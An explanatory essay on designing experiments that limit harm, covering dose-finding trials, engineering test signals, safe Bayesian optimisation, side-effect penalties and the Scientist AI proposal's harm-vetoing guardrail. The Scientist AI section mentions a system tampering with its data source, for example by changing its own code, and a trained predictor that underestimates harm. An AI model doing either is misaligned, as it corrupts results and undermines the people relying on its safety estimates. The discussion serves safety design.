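The limited design overdosed about two fewer patients than the unlimited one and caused toxic reactions in about two fewer, but its final error was 13% larger. Part of this difference comes from the criteria, since one design is D-optimal and the other concentrates on the slope. The limit also meant that many patients got doses too low to treat their cancer, which the table doesn't show.

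In this trial, the unlimited information-seeking design overdosed fewer patients than any of the three rules below it. Learning the slope requires both low and high doses, whereas a rule that always aims at the maximum tolerated dose will often overshoot it.

#### The patient in the trial and the patients after it

Statisticians who design these trials disagree about how much risk current patients should bear to help later ones. Sverdlov and colleagues quote the World Medical Association's principle that the goal of gaining knowledge "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research subjects". The natural way to follow this principle is to give each patient whichever dose currently looks best.

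Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011), in *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*, argue that trying to protect each patient by giving them the dose that looks best so far can go badly wrong. They simulated trials of this rule in which the response was highest at a dose in the middle of the range. With three starting patients, about 11% of the trials got stuck at the lowest or highest dose, and going from 100 patients to 400 hardly helped. Starting with 12 patients reduced this to under 2%.

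The alternative divides information by a penalty. Each patient's penalty is the squared distance between their dose and the best dose, plus a constant $c$. For a straight line, the best design then has an average squared distance from the best dose of $c$. With $c = 0.1$, half the patients could get a dose 0.32 above the best one and half a dose 0.32 below it, while D-optimality would put them at the ends of the range, ±1. Each patient in the penalised design provides a tenth as much information about the slope as one in the D-optimal design. None of the penalised trials got stuck when the response was continuous, and very few did when it was yes or no.

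For some questions the conflict almost disappears. When the response follows a straight line, the experimenter can keep the estimated slope within sensible bounds, which prevents the procedure from getting stuck. Fedorov and colleagues report that giving each patient the dose that currently looks best then locates the true best dose as precisely, in the long run, as giving everyone an extreme dose. If the noise is the same size as the slope, the total squared distance from the best dose after 400 patients is roughly 6, compared with 400 when everyone gets an extreme dose. This method estimates the slope poorly, but an experimenter who only needs one good dose has little reason to put patients' health at risk for a more precise slope.

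Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, express the disagreement as a single number, $\lambda$. Their rule adds the expected loss for the current patient to $\lambda$ times the expected loss for the next one, so $\lambda$ here is a weight on a later patient, not a penalty for harm. In 10,000 simulated trials, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 lowered the error of the final estimate from 66.9 to 58.6 mg/m² and the share of patients overdosed from 29.6% to 27.0%. Giving later patients more weight can reduce overdoses within the same trial because nearly everyone in it is treated after someone else.

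However, doctors and patients may find this rule hard to accept. In about 15% of the steps from one patient to the next, it raised the dose after a toxic reaction or lowered it when there had been none. These choices may be right on average, but a doctor would have to explain to a patient why they are getting a higher dose after the previous patient had a toxic reaction.

#### Penalties for toxicity and for failure

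A drug trial can harm patients with toxic doses or with useless ones. Dragalin and Fedorov proposed a penalty in 2006 that covers both, which *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (2025) uses in a form equivalent to

$$\phi = \frac{1}{p_E^{\,C_E}\,(1-p_T)^{C_T}} .$$

Here $p_E$ is the probability of a good response to the dose, $p_T$ is the probability of toxicity, and the constants $C_E$ and $C_T$ set how much each kind of failure matters. The design maximises information per unit of average penalty. If both constants are 1, a dose with a 50% chance of a good response and a 10% chance of toxicity has a penalty of 2.2. A dose with a 60% chance of a good response and a 50% chance of toxicity has a penalty of 3.3, so it must be 1.5 times as informative to match the first. Raising $C_T$ to 2 increases this to 2.7 times.

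*Adaptive Model-Based Approach for Designing Dose-Finding Studies*, by Dragalin, Fedorov and Wu, presents penalised designs as a way to estimate the response as accurately as possible while respecting the ethical case for safe and effective doses. But Alam and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve patients' treatment as much as they expected, and went on to combine it with other criteria. Adding a penalty does not guarantee that fewer patients get bad doses, so a reviewer should ask for the simulated number of patients at each dose, with and without the penalty.

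Comparing two treatments raises the same problem. Metelkina and Pronzato (2017), in *Information-Regret Compromise in Covariate-Adaptive Treatment Allocation*, weigh information against the number of people who get the worse treatment. In a simple version, where a share $w$ of the patients gets the worse treatment and the noise is equal in both groups, the number of patients needed for a given precision is proportional to $1/(w(1-w))$, so the number on the worse treatment is proportional to $1/(1-w)$. Lowering $w$ from 50% to 30% requires 19% more patients in all but puts 29% fewer on the worse treatment. Lowering it to 10% requires 2.8 times as many patients as an equal split and puts 44% fewer on the worse treatment. No allocation can cut the number on the worse treatment by more than half, compared with an equal split, without losing precision.

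### Test signals in engineering

Engineers who want to control a machine or a chemical plant first need a model of how it responds. Estimating that model from data is called system identification. The experimenter varies an input, such as the position of a valve, and records the output. The sequence of input values is called the test signal, and designing it is another way of choosing an experiment.

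Suppose the output depends on the current input $u_t$ and the previous one:

$$y_t = b_0u_t + b_1u_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t .$$

For a long signal, the determinant of the information matrix is proportional to $r_0^2 - r_1^2$, where $r_0$ is the average of $u_t^2$ and $r_1$ is the average of $u_tu_{t-1}$. If the input must stay between −1 and 1, $r_0$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the signal is always at −1 or 1. The best signal therefore switches between the extremes so that $r_1$ is zero, for example by repeating the pattern 1, 1, −1, −1. If the signal alternates between 1 and −1 at every step, $r_1$ is −1 and the determinant is zero, so the data can't separate the two effects.

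Engineers often limit the signal's power, meaning its average squared value, instead of its amplitude. If the power can't exceed 1, the switching signal is still optimal, but so is a signal that is 0 for 99 steps and then 10 for one step. A power limit suits damage that builds up with the square of the disturbance. But the spike to 10 would burst a pipe that fails at 8, so a plant with such a pipe needs an amplitude limit. Of all signals with the same power, those that switch between two opposite values have the lowest peak, so a signal that is always at one end or the other of a narrow range can be gentler on the plant than one that is usually 0.

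#### Asking for just enough accuracy

The older approach to test signals is to fix the power and look for the most accurate model. Bombois and colleagues reverse this. They consider a plant that is already running under an unsatisfactory controller, which the engineers want to replace. Any test signal disturbs production, so the aim is to disturb it as little as possible while learning enough to design a good replacement. Rojas, Aguero and colleagues (2008) describe the procedure in two steps:

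1. Work out how uncertain the model can be if the new controller is still to perform well enough on the real plant.
2. Find the test signal with the smallest cost that reduces the uncertainty to that level.

The first step has an advantage over choosing how heavily to weigh harm against information, because the required accuracy follows from what the model is for. *Applications Oriented Input Design in Time-Domain Through Cyclic Methods* (2014) states the requirement as the largest loss of control performance the engineers will accept. The second step still requires a definition of cost. Bombois and colleagues use a weighted sum of the power of the disturbances to the plant's input and to its output.

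A running plant's ordinary fluctuations also provide some information about how it responds. Bombois and colleagues show that if the existing controller is complex enough, engineers can reach any required accuracy without a test signal, provided they can wait. For example, if they need 100 units of information and each hour provides 0.1 units plus an amount equal to the test signal's power, they would need 1,000 hours without a test signal.

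| Length of the experiment | Power of the test signal | Power × hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 500 hours | 0.1 | 50 |
| 100 hours | 0.9 | 90 |
| 10 hours | 9.9 | 99 |

The shortest experiment has by far the strongest signal and also does the most total damage, if damage is proportional to power. If saving time matters most, Bombois and colleagues recommend making the signal as strong as the equipment allows and stopping as soon as the model is accurate enough. If limiting the disturbance matters most, they recommend running the experiment for as long as possible. A tight deadline can therefore push the signal to the equipment's limit even when the criterion does not favour extremes.

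According to *On Optimal Input Design for Feed-forward Control* (2013), the required power also increases with the noise, the accuracy the application needs, and how certain the engineers want to be of reaching that accuracy. An engineer who asks for 99.9% confidence when 95% would be enough therefore needs a larger disturbance.

Least costly identification doesn't guard against model error. Bombois and colleagues assume that their model can represent the true plant, so a long and gentle experiment may meet the accuracy requirement without showing how the plant behaves under large disturbances. The new controller would then be reliable only near the conditions in which the engineers tested the plant.

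## Choosing experiments when the harms are uncertain

A limit or a penalty only helps if somebody knows roughly how much harm each setting does. Often nobody does, and the experimenter has to learn about the harm from the same experiments that might cause it. Several methods therefore start from settings believed to be safe and move away from them only as far as the results justify. Others try to penalise any large change to the world, or have a separate system veto experiments that look dangerous.

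### Safe active learning

Safe active learning adds a second model, which predicts safety, to a selector that looks for information. Zimmer, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning how to safely explore dynamic systems*, describe how researchers at the engineering company Bosch use it on car engines. It needs a safety indicator, which is a quantity the instruments can measure during the experiment, such as pressure. Experts usually know which pressures are dangerous, but not which combinations of settings produce them. The procedure has five steps:

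1. Take a few measurements in a small area that experts consider safe.
2. Fit one Gaussian process to the outcome of interest and another to the safety indicator.
3. For every candidate setting, calculate the probability that the indicator will stay within its safe range.
4. Discard the candidates for which this probability is below a required level, such as 95%.
5. Run the remaining candidate with the most uncertain outcome, add the new readings to both models, and repeat from step 3.

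The required level depends on what could go wrong. Zimmer and colleagues suggest a level close to 100% if the engine might explode and a lower one if it might merely shut down.

Suppose the setting can be anything from 0 to 10, and the indicator is the margin below the critical pressure, so a positive margin is safe. The safety model is a Gaussian process with a mean of 0 and the kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2}$. A precise measurement at 0 finds a margin of 2. The probability that a run at $x$ is safe is then

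$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2e^{-x^2}}{\sqrt{1-e^{-2x^2}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is at least 95% for settings up to 0.67. The outcome is most uncertain at the setting furthest from the data, so the selector goes to 0.67 next. If the margin there turns out to be 1.8, the edge of the allowed area moves out to 1.22. If it is only 0.5, the edge moves to 0.80. An older version of the method only classified settings as safe or unsafe. Predicting the margin itself makes the selector slow down as it gets close to the critical level.

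The selector still goes to an extreme, now the edge of the area it classifies as safe. The chance of a violation there is 5%, the highest allowed. Over 20 independent runs at that risk, the chance of at least one violation is 64%. Raising the required probability of safety to 99.9% per run lowers this to 2%, but the first step then goes only to 0.42.

The example also depends on what the safety model assumes about settings without data. With a mean of 0, a setting far from the data has a 50% chance of being safe, so the selector can't choose it. With a mean of 2, every setting has a 97.7% chance of being safe before the first measurement, and the selector may go straight to 10. A reviewer can check for this by asking for the model's predicted safety, before any data, at the most extreme setting.

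Zimmer and colleagues tested the selector on the fuel system of a real car, where it controlled the engine speed and the fuel pump. The pressure never exceeded the limit of 18 MPa. Because pressure can depend on whether the engine is speeding up or slowing down, the selector planned gradual ramps and checked each whole ramp for safety, including the stretch from the previous setting. The team also collected data with two standard test signals. When predicting the data from either signal, models trained on the selector's data did at least as well as models trained on data from the other signal. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one system, with a single well-understood danger that a gauge can measure instantly.

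### SafeOpt and its guarantee

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm for finding the best setting rather than learning the whole curve. SafeOpt has no separate safety indicator. A run is safe if its expected outcome is at least some threshold $h$, so a low outcome counts as the harm.

SafeOpt relies on a number $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, which is the most the outcome can change per unit of distance between settings. Each round goes as follows:

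1. Calculate an interval for the outcome at each setting, using the results so far. In the first round, the only settings known to be safe are those in a starting set.
2. Certify new settings as safe. If the lower end of the interval at a safe setting $x$ is $\ell(x)$, then any setting $x'$ with $\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$ is safe too, where $d$ is the distance between them.
3. Find the safe settings where a good result could certify at least one new setting.
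4. Find the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best.
5. Run whichever setting from steps 3 and 4 has the widest interval.

Suppose the threshold is 0, $L$ is 1 and the outcome at a setting is at least 2. Every setting within 2 units is then certified. But if the outcome can actually change by 4 per unit, it could fall below the threshold just over half a unit away.

The theorem covers the whole search, unlike the 95% rule, which covers one run at a time. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where the experimenter chooses $\delta$, every run is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. The proof assumes that:

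- every setting in the starting set really is safe
- $L$ is correct, or too high
- the outcome curve is no rougher than a known bound $B$, measured in a way that depends on the kernel
- the noise averages zero and never exceeds a known size
- the intervals are as wide as the proof requires.

The last condition is very demanding. The intervals must extend $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations in each direction, where

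$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$$

and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ runs could give about the curve. Suppose $\delta$ is 5% and ten runs could give at most 1 nat. At the tenth run, $\beta_t$ is over 44,000, so the intervals extend more than 200 standard deviations each way. A search with such wide intervals would hardly move. Narrower ones make it practical, but then the theorem no longer covers it.

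SafeOpt also can't cross an unsafe gap between two safe ranges. If doses from 0 to 3 and from 6 to 8 are safe but those in between are not, a search that starts at 1 will never reach 7, even if 7 is the best dose. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only that SafeOpt will find the best setting it can reach safely from where it starts.

Tests of SafeOpt used random functions, film ratings and recorded muscle responses from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. An unconstrained search soon chose settings below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt did so very rarely. In one example, the unconstrained search's fourth recommendation was a film the user disliked.

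Neither SafeOpt nor safe active learning can protect against harm that doesn't appear in a reading, such as kidney damage that develops after the last blood sample. Both may certify a harmful dose as safe and then use it as a starting point for trying higher doses.

### How well safe methods work when their assumptions fail

A Gaussian process has hyperparameters, which are numbers chosen in advance that set, for example, how quickly the curve can vary. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) warns that safety depends heavily on them, and cites a 2019 report of violations caused by wrong values. In the pressure example, suppose the safety model assumes that the margin varies half as fast as it really does. After the measurement at 0, it allows settings up to 1.35 instead of 0.67. The calculated risk at 1.35 is 5%, but under the correct model it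 is 37%. LoSBO, a newer variant of SafeOpt, removes the dependence on hyperparameters by certifying safety using only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but the user still has to know that bound.

Safe methods can also fail when their assumptions about noise are wrong. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) write that most of these methods assume that very large measurement errors are extremely rare and that the noise is equally strong everywhere. If the noise is normally distributed, an error exceeds three standard deviations in a given direction about once in 740 readings, compared with about once in 144 for a heavier-tailed distribution of the same variance (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). Tokmak and colleagues instead derive intervals from samples of the noise, prove that their algorithm is safe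 with high probability, and test it on a simulated robot arm.

Five trials without a violation are weak evidence that a method is safe. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) reports that its new method had much less cumulative regret (the total shortfall from the best possible outcome) than an ordinary safe-set method, at 20.21 against 82.83. Neither method had a violation in five trials. But even if 45% of all trials included a violation, five in a row without one would happen about 5% of the time.

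Safety can also mean not experimenting. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) tests a version of SafeOpt that returns to standard care when a new option looks too risky. Its rate of safety violations stayed below the allowed limit, while a search without safety constraints far exceeded it. With more tolerance, the algorithm returned to standard care less often and found better options. This approach suits medicine, where there is usually an established treatment to return to.

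The method must also be fast, because an engine test can't pause for long between settings. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (2025) trains a neural network on simulated functions beforehand, so that the network can choose settings immediately during the real experiment. How reliably it avoids unsafe settings presumably depends on how closely the simulated functions resemble the real system.

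### Searching along the boundary on purpose

Other methods deliberately test just inside and just outside the limit of what works, because the best solution is often near it. For example, a reactor may be most productive at the highest temperature its walls can stand, and an engineer who wants to run it at that temperature needs to know what it is. As Sui and colleagues point out, methods that locate such a boundary take measurements on both sides of it, so they don't meet a requirement that every run be safe. BO-ACL, a method in the fuselage paper that tries to learn the boundary, gave useful information about the constraint but less protection than the safe-set methods.

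In the earlier example, all the vessels in a batch burst at the same unknown pressure between 0 and 10. If pressures below that do no damage, testing at the midpoint of the remaining range each time finds the bursting pressure to within 0.01 in ten tests, but bursts five vessels on average. Raising the pressure in steps of 0.01 until a vessel bursts takes about 500 tests on average, but bursts only one vessel.

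Avoiding any bursts at all is harder. If a test shows only whether the vessel burst, an engineer who sees it survive a pressure of 7 can't tell whether it would burst at 7.1 or at 9.9, so steadily raising the pressure will eventually burst it. Raising the pressure safely is much easier with a reading that worsens gradually, such as the strain in the vessel's wall, because it can give warning before the vessel bursts.

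Searching along the boundary is reasonable when crossing it only wastes a run, such as when a glue recipe fails to set. But an engineer may use the same software for vessels with people nearby, where crossing the boundary could injure someone, so it is worth checking what "infeasible" means in each case.

### General penalties on side effects

All these methods need someone to name the harm in advance. Researchers who study AI agents have proposed penalties that avoid this requirement by measuring how much an action changes what is possible afterwards. Two well-known versions are relative reachability and attainable utility preservation.

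Relative reachability compares the states of the world that can still be reached after an action with those that could be reached if nobody had acted. With $N$ listed states, the penalty for an experiment $x$ is

$$\frac1N\sum_s \max\{0,\; R_0(s) - R_x(s)\},$$

where $R_0(s)$ is how easily state $s$ can be reached without the experiment and $R_x(s)$ is how easily it can be reached afterwards, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

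The vessel in the earlier example has four possible states: empty, full, heated and burst. After a mild test, all four are still reachable, so the penalty is 0. After a test that bursts the vessel, only "burst" is reachable, and the penalty is 0.75. In the one-slope model, the severe test at 10 gives 2.83 more bits of information than the mild test at 1, so the selector will choose the mild test only if the weight on the penalty is above 3.8 bits.

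Attainable utility preservation uses a list of tasks instead of states. The penalty is the average change, up or down, in how well the agent could do each task. If the agent could score 10 at heating water and 6 at storing gas with the vessel intact, and 0 at both once it has burst, the penalty for bursting it is 8.

Both penalties could catch damage that nobody thought to list as a harm, but they have serious gaps as a way of scoring experiments:

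- Temporary suffering may cost nothing under relative reachability. If a dose causes a day of severe pain and the patient then recovers fully, every state may be as reachable as before.
- Trivial losses can count as much as serious ones. Using up the last of a dye permanently rules out some states, just as bursting a vessel does.
- The penalty depends on what the model covers. Ten people standing next to the vessel make no difference unless the listed states or tasks involve them.
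- Attainable utility preservation can penalise knowledge itself. Suppose one of two catalysts makes 10 units of a product and the other makes none, and nobody knows which is which. A chemist who has to guess can expect 5 units. A harmless experiment that settles the question raises this to 10, and the improvement counts as a penalty of 5.

The problem with knowledge is especially awkward for an experiment selector, because its purpose is to produce knowledge. One solution would be to calculate the value of each task as if the agent's knowledge had stayed the same. Even then, the penalties seem more useful for flagging high-penalty experiments for someone to look at closely than as the only protection, because an experiment with a low penalty could still be harmful.

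### The Scientist AI's experiment generator

The proposal for a Scientist AI leaves the judgement about harm to a separate predictor. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, this predictor belongs to a system that explains data and answers questions but has no goals of its own. Research with it would go in a cycle:

1. The system assigns probabilities to many theories that could explain the data.
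2. A generator samples an experiment. The more information the experiment is expected to give about the theories, the more likely the generator is to produce it.
3. The predictor acts as a guardrail. It estimates the probability that the experiment will do harm and rejects it if this is above a threshold.
4. People carry out the experiment or simulate it, and the results join the data.

There are too many possible experiments to list and score one at a time, so the proposal is to train the generator as a neural network, using a second network that estimates information gain. To train the second network, the system repeatedly draws a candidate experiment and a theory and simulates the outcome, so training requires no real experiments. Because the information gain estimate doesn't measure harm, only the guardrail and the people who run the experiments protect against it.

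The guardrail estimates the probability that an experiment would violate at least one of several plausible interpretations of a safety rule. This is meant to make it cautious when the rule is ambiguous.

The proposal also covers tampering, where the system produces "information" by interfering with its source, for example by changing its own code. The suggested solution is to exclude such actions from the scope of the experiment and to treat the AI's computations as outside the world the experiment can affect. These measures protect the integrity of the data, but they don't stop an experiment at a chemical plant from polluting a river downstream, because polluting the river doesn't tamper with any measurement.

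#### What the group has published since

LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI, published two accounts of the system in 2026 that are relevant to experiments. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that informative experiments can be harmful, but say the system doesn't run experiments and has no desire for new knowledge. If two theories fit the data equally well, it "rests in that ambiguity" and averages their predictions. They add that users cannot give it a drive to resolve uncertainty.

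This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 plan for a generator that favours informative experiments. They are compatible if the generator is a separate tool that people choose to use, and the core predictor has no stake in what it produces. But even if the predictor doesn't seek experiments, that gives little assurance about the generator, which is built to find them.

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. Applied to experiments, a rule like this could be too lenient where the risk is already high. If it allowed the odds to rise tenfold, an experiment could raise a 0.1% risk of harm to about 1%, or a 10% risk to about 53%. A separate limit on the absolute increase in risk would prevent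 this.

They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The chance is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among all those with a similar training error, and the second is how much training can multiply that share. They argue that the share is tiny, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They also expect training not to multiply it much, because the predictor is never rewarded for the effects of its answers.

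For experiments, the more worrying failure is an honest mistake by the predictor. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harms that come from a lack of data or computing power, and treat the adequacy of the data for recognising the relevant hazards as a separate question. They also note that a predictor can be overconfident about rare questions, much as well-established theories sometimes fail when new experiments reach untested conditions. A generator that favours information will tend to propose experiments that reach such conditions, and a completely honest predictor may approve a harmful one.

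### Picking an experiment after the veto

How much a veto helps depends on how the selector chooses among the experiments that pass. Suppose the 200 most informative of 1,000 candidate experiments are all harmful. The veto never rejects a safe experiment, and it misses each harmful one with a probability of 1%, independently of the others.

The veto removes about 198 of the 200 harmful experiments, but a selector that picks the highest-scoring, most informative experiment left will run a harmful one if even one gets through. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

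The selector could instead sample experiments with probability proportional to their information gain. If every harmful experiment is twice as informative as every safe one, the two harmful experiments that get through on average have a combined weight of 4, compared with 800 for the safe ones. The chance of running a harmful experiment is then about 0.5%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Each row below makes one change to the example.

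| Change to the example | Chance of harm, taking the highest score | Chance of harm, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 0.5% |
| The veto misses 0.1% of harmful experiments | 18% | 0.05% |
| The veto misses 10% | Almost 100% | 4.8% |
| Harmful experiments are 10 times as informative | 87% | 2.4% |
| Harmful experiments are 100 times as informative | 87% | 18% |
| 900 of the 1,000 candidates are harmful | Almost 100% | 15% |
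| Harm is unrelated to information | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The veto misses all 200 together, with a 1% chance | 1% | 0.3% |
| Sampling uses the tenth power of the gain | 87% | 61% |

Sampling spreads the probability of selection across many safe candidates, so it protects less when there are few of them or when the harmful ones are far more informative. If the selector keeps choosing, sampling also only delays the selection of a harmful experiment. After 100 choices, each from a new list like the original one, the chance of having selected at least one harmful experiment is 39%.

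The disadvantage of taking the highest score nearly disappears if the veto's mistakes all happen together, as they might if they all come from one missing fact, such as an unknown toxic by-product. Real mistakes probably fall somewhere between independent and simultaneous, since a model tends to make similar mistakes on similar experiments. Anyone who quotes a veto's error rate should therefore also find out whether its errors cluster.

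The last row matters for the Scientist AI because the 2025 proposal says only that the probability of an experiment should increase with its information gain, and the tenth power meets that condition. It makes a harmful experiment 1,024 times as likely to be chosen as a safe one, instead of twice as likely. Developers may be tempted to use a high power because sampling yields less information on average than always choosing the most informative experiment. If the gains are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, sampling in proportion to gain yields two thirds of the maximum on average. The power therefore affects safety as well as information gain, and a reviewer should know its value.

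### What human review adds

Automated systems differ in what they leave to people. In the engine tests at Bosch, the algorithm chose the measurements, but people had already decided how much pressure was safe and where the first measurements could be taken. The team also studied the method on a simulator before connecting it to a car. Under the Scientist AI proposal, people run each experiment. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an intermediate arrangement in which the predictor's estimates and explicit criteria determine whether an action can go ahead, needs human approval or should be replaced by a safer alternative.

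Suppose a person reviews the top-scoring experiment that passes the veto, and recognises 90% of harmful experiments. If the selector offers the next experiment on its list after each rejection, the chance that a harmful one eventually runs is 18%, because the person may have to catch several in a row. The chance drops to 8.7% if the first rejection stops the process until someone finds out why the veto missed the harmful experiment.

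This assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the veto's. A reviewer who mainly reads the software's explanation of why an experiment is safe is likely to miss the same things. Reviewers add more when they have information that isn't in the model, such as who lives downstream, whether those people agreed to the risk, or whether a milder experiment would answer the question. It may help if reviewers write down their concerns before they see the software's estimate.

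Reviewing every run isn't practical if a selector chooses hundreds a day. People could approve a list of settings in advance for a selector based only on variance, but not for safe active learning, because each new reading changes which settings count as safe. They can still approve the rules in advance: the outer limits of the permitted region, the largest step from one setting to the next, and the readings that will stop the experiment until someone checks them.
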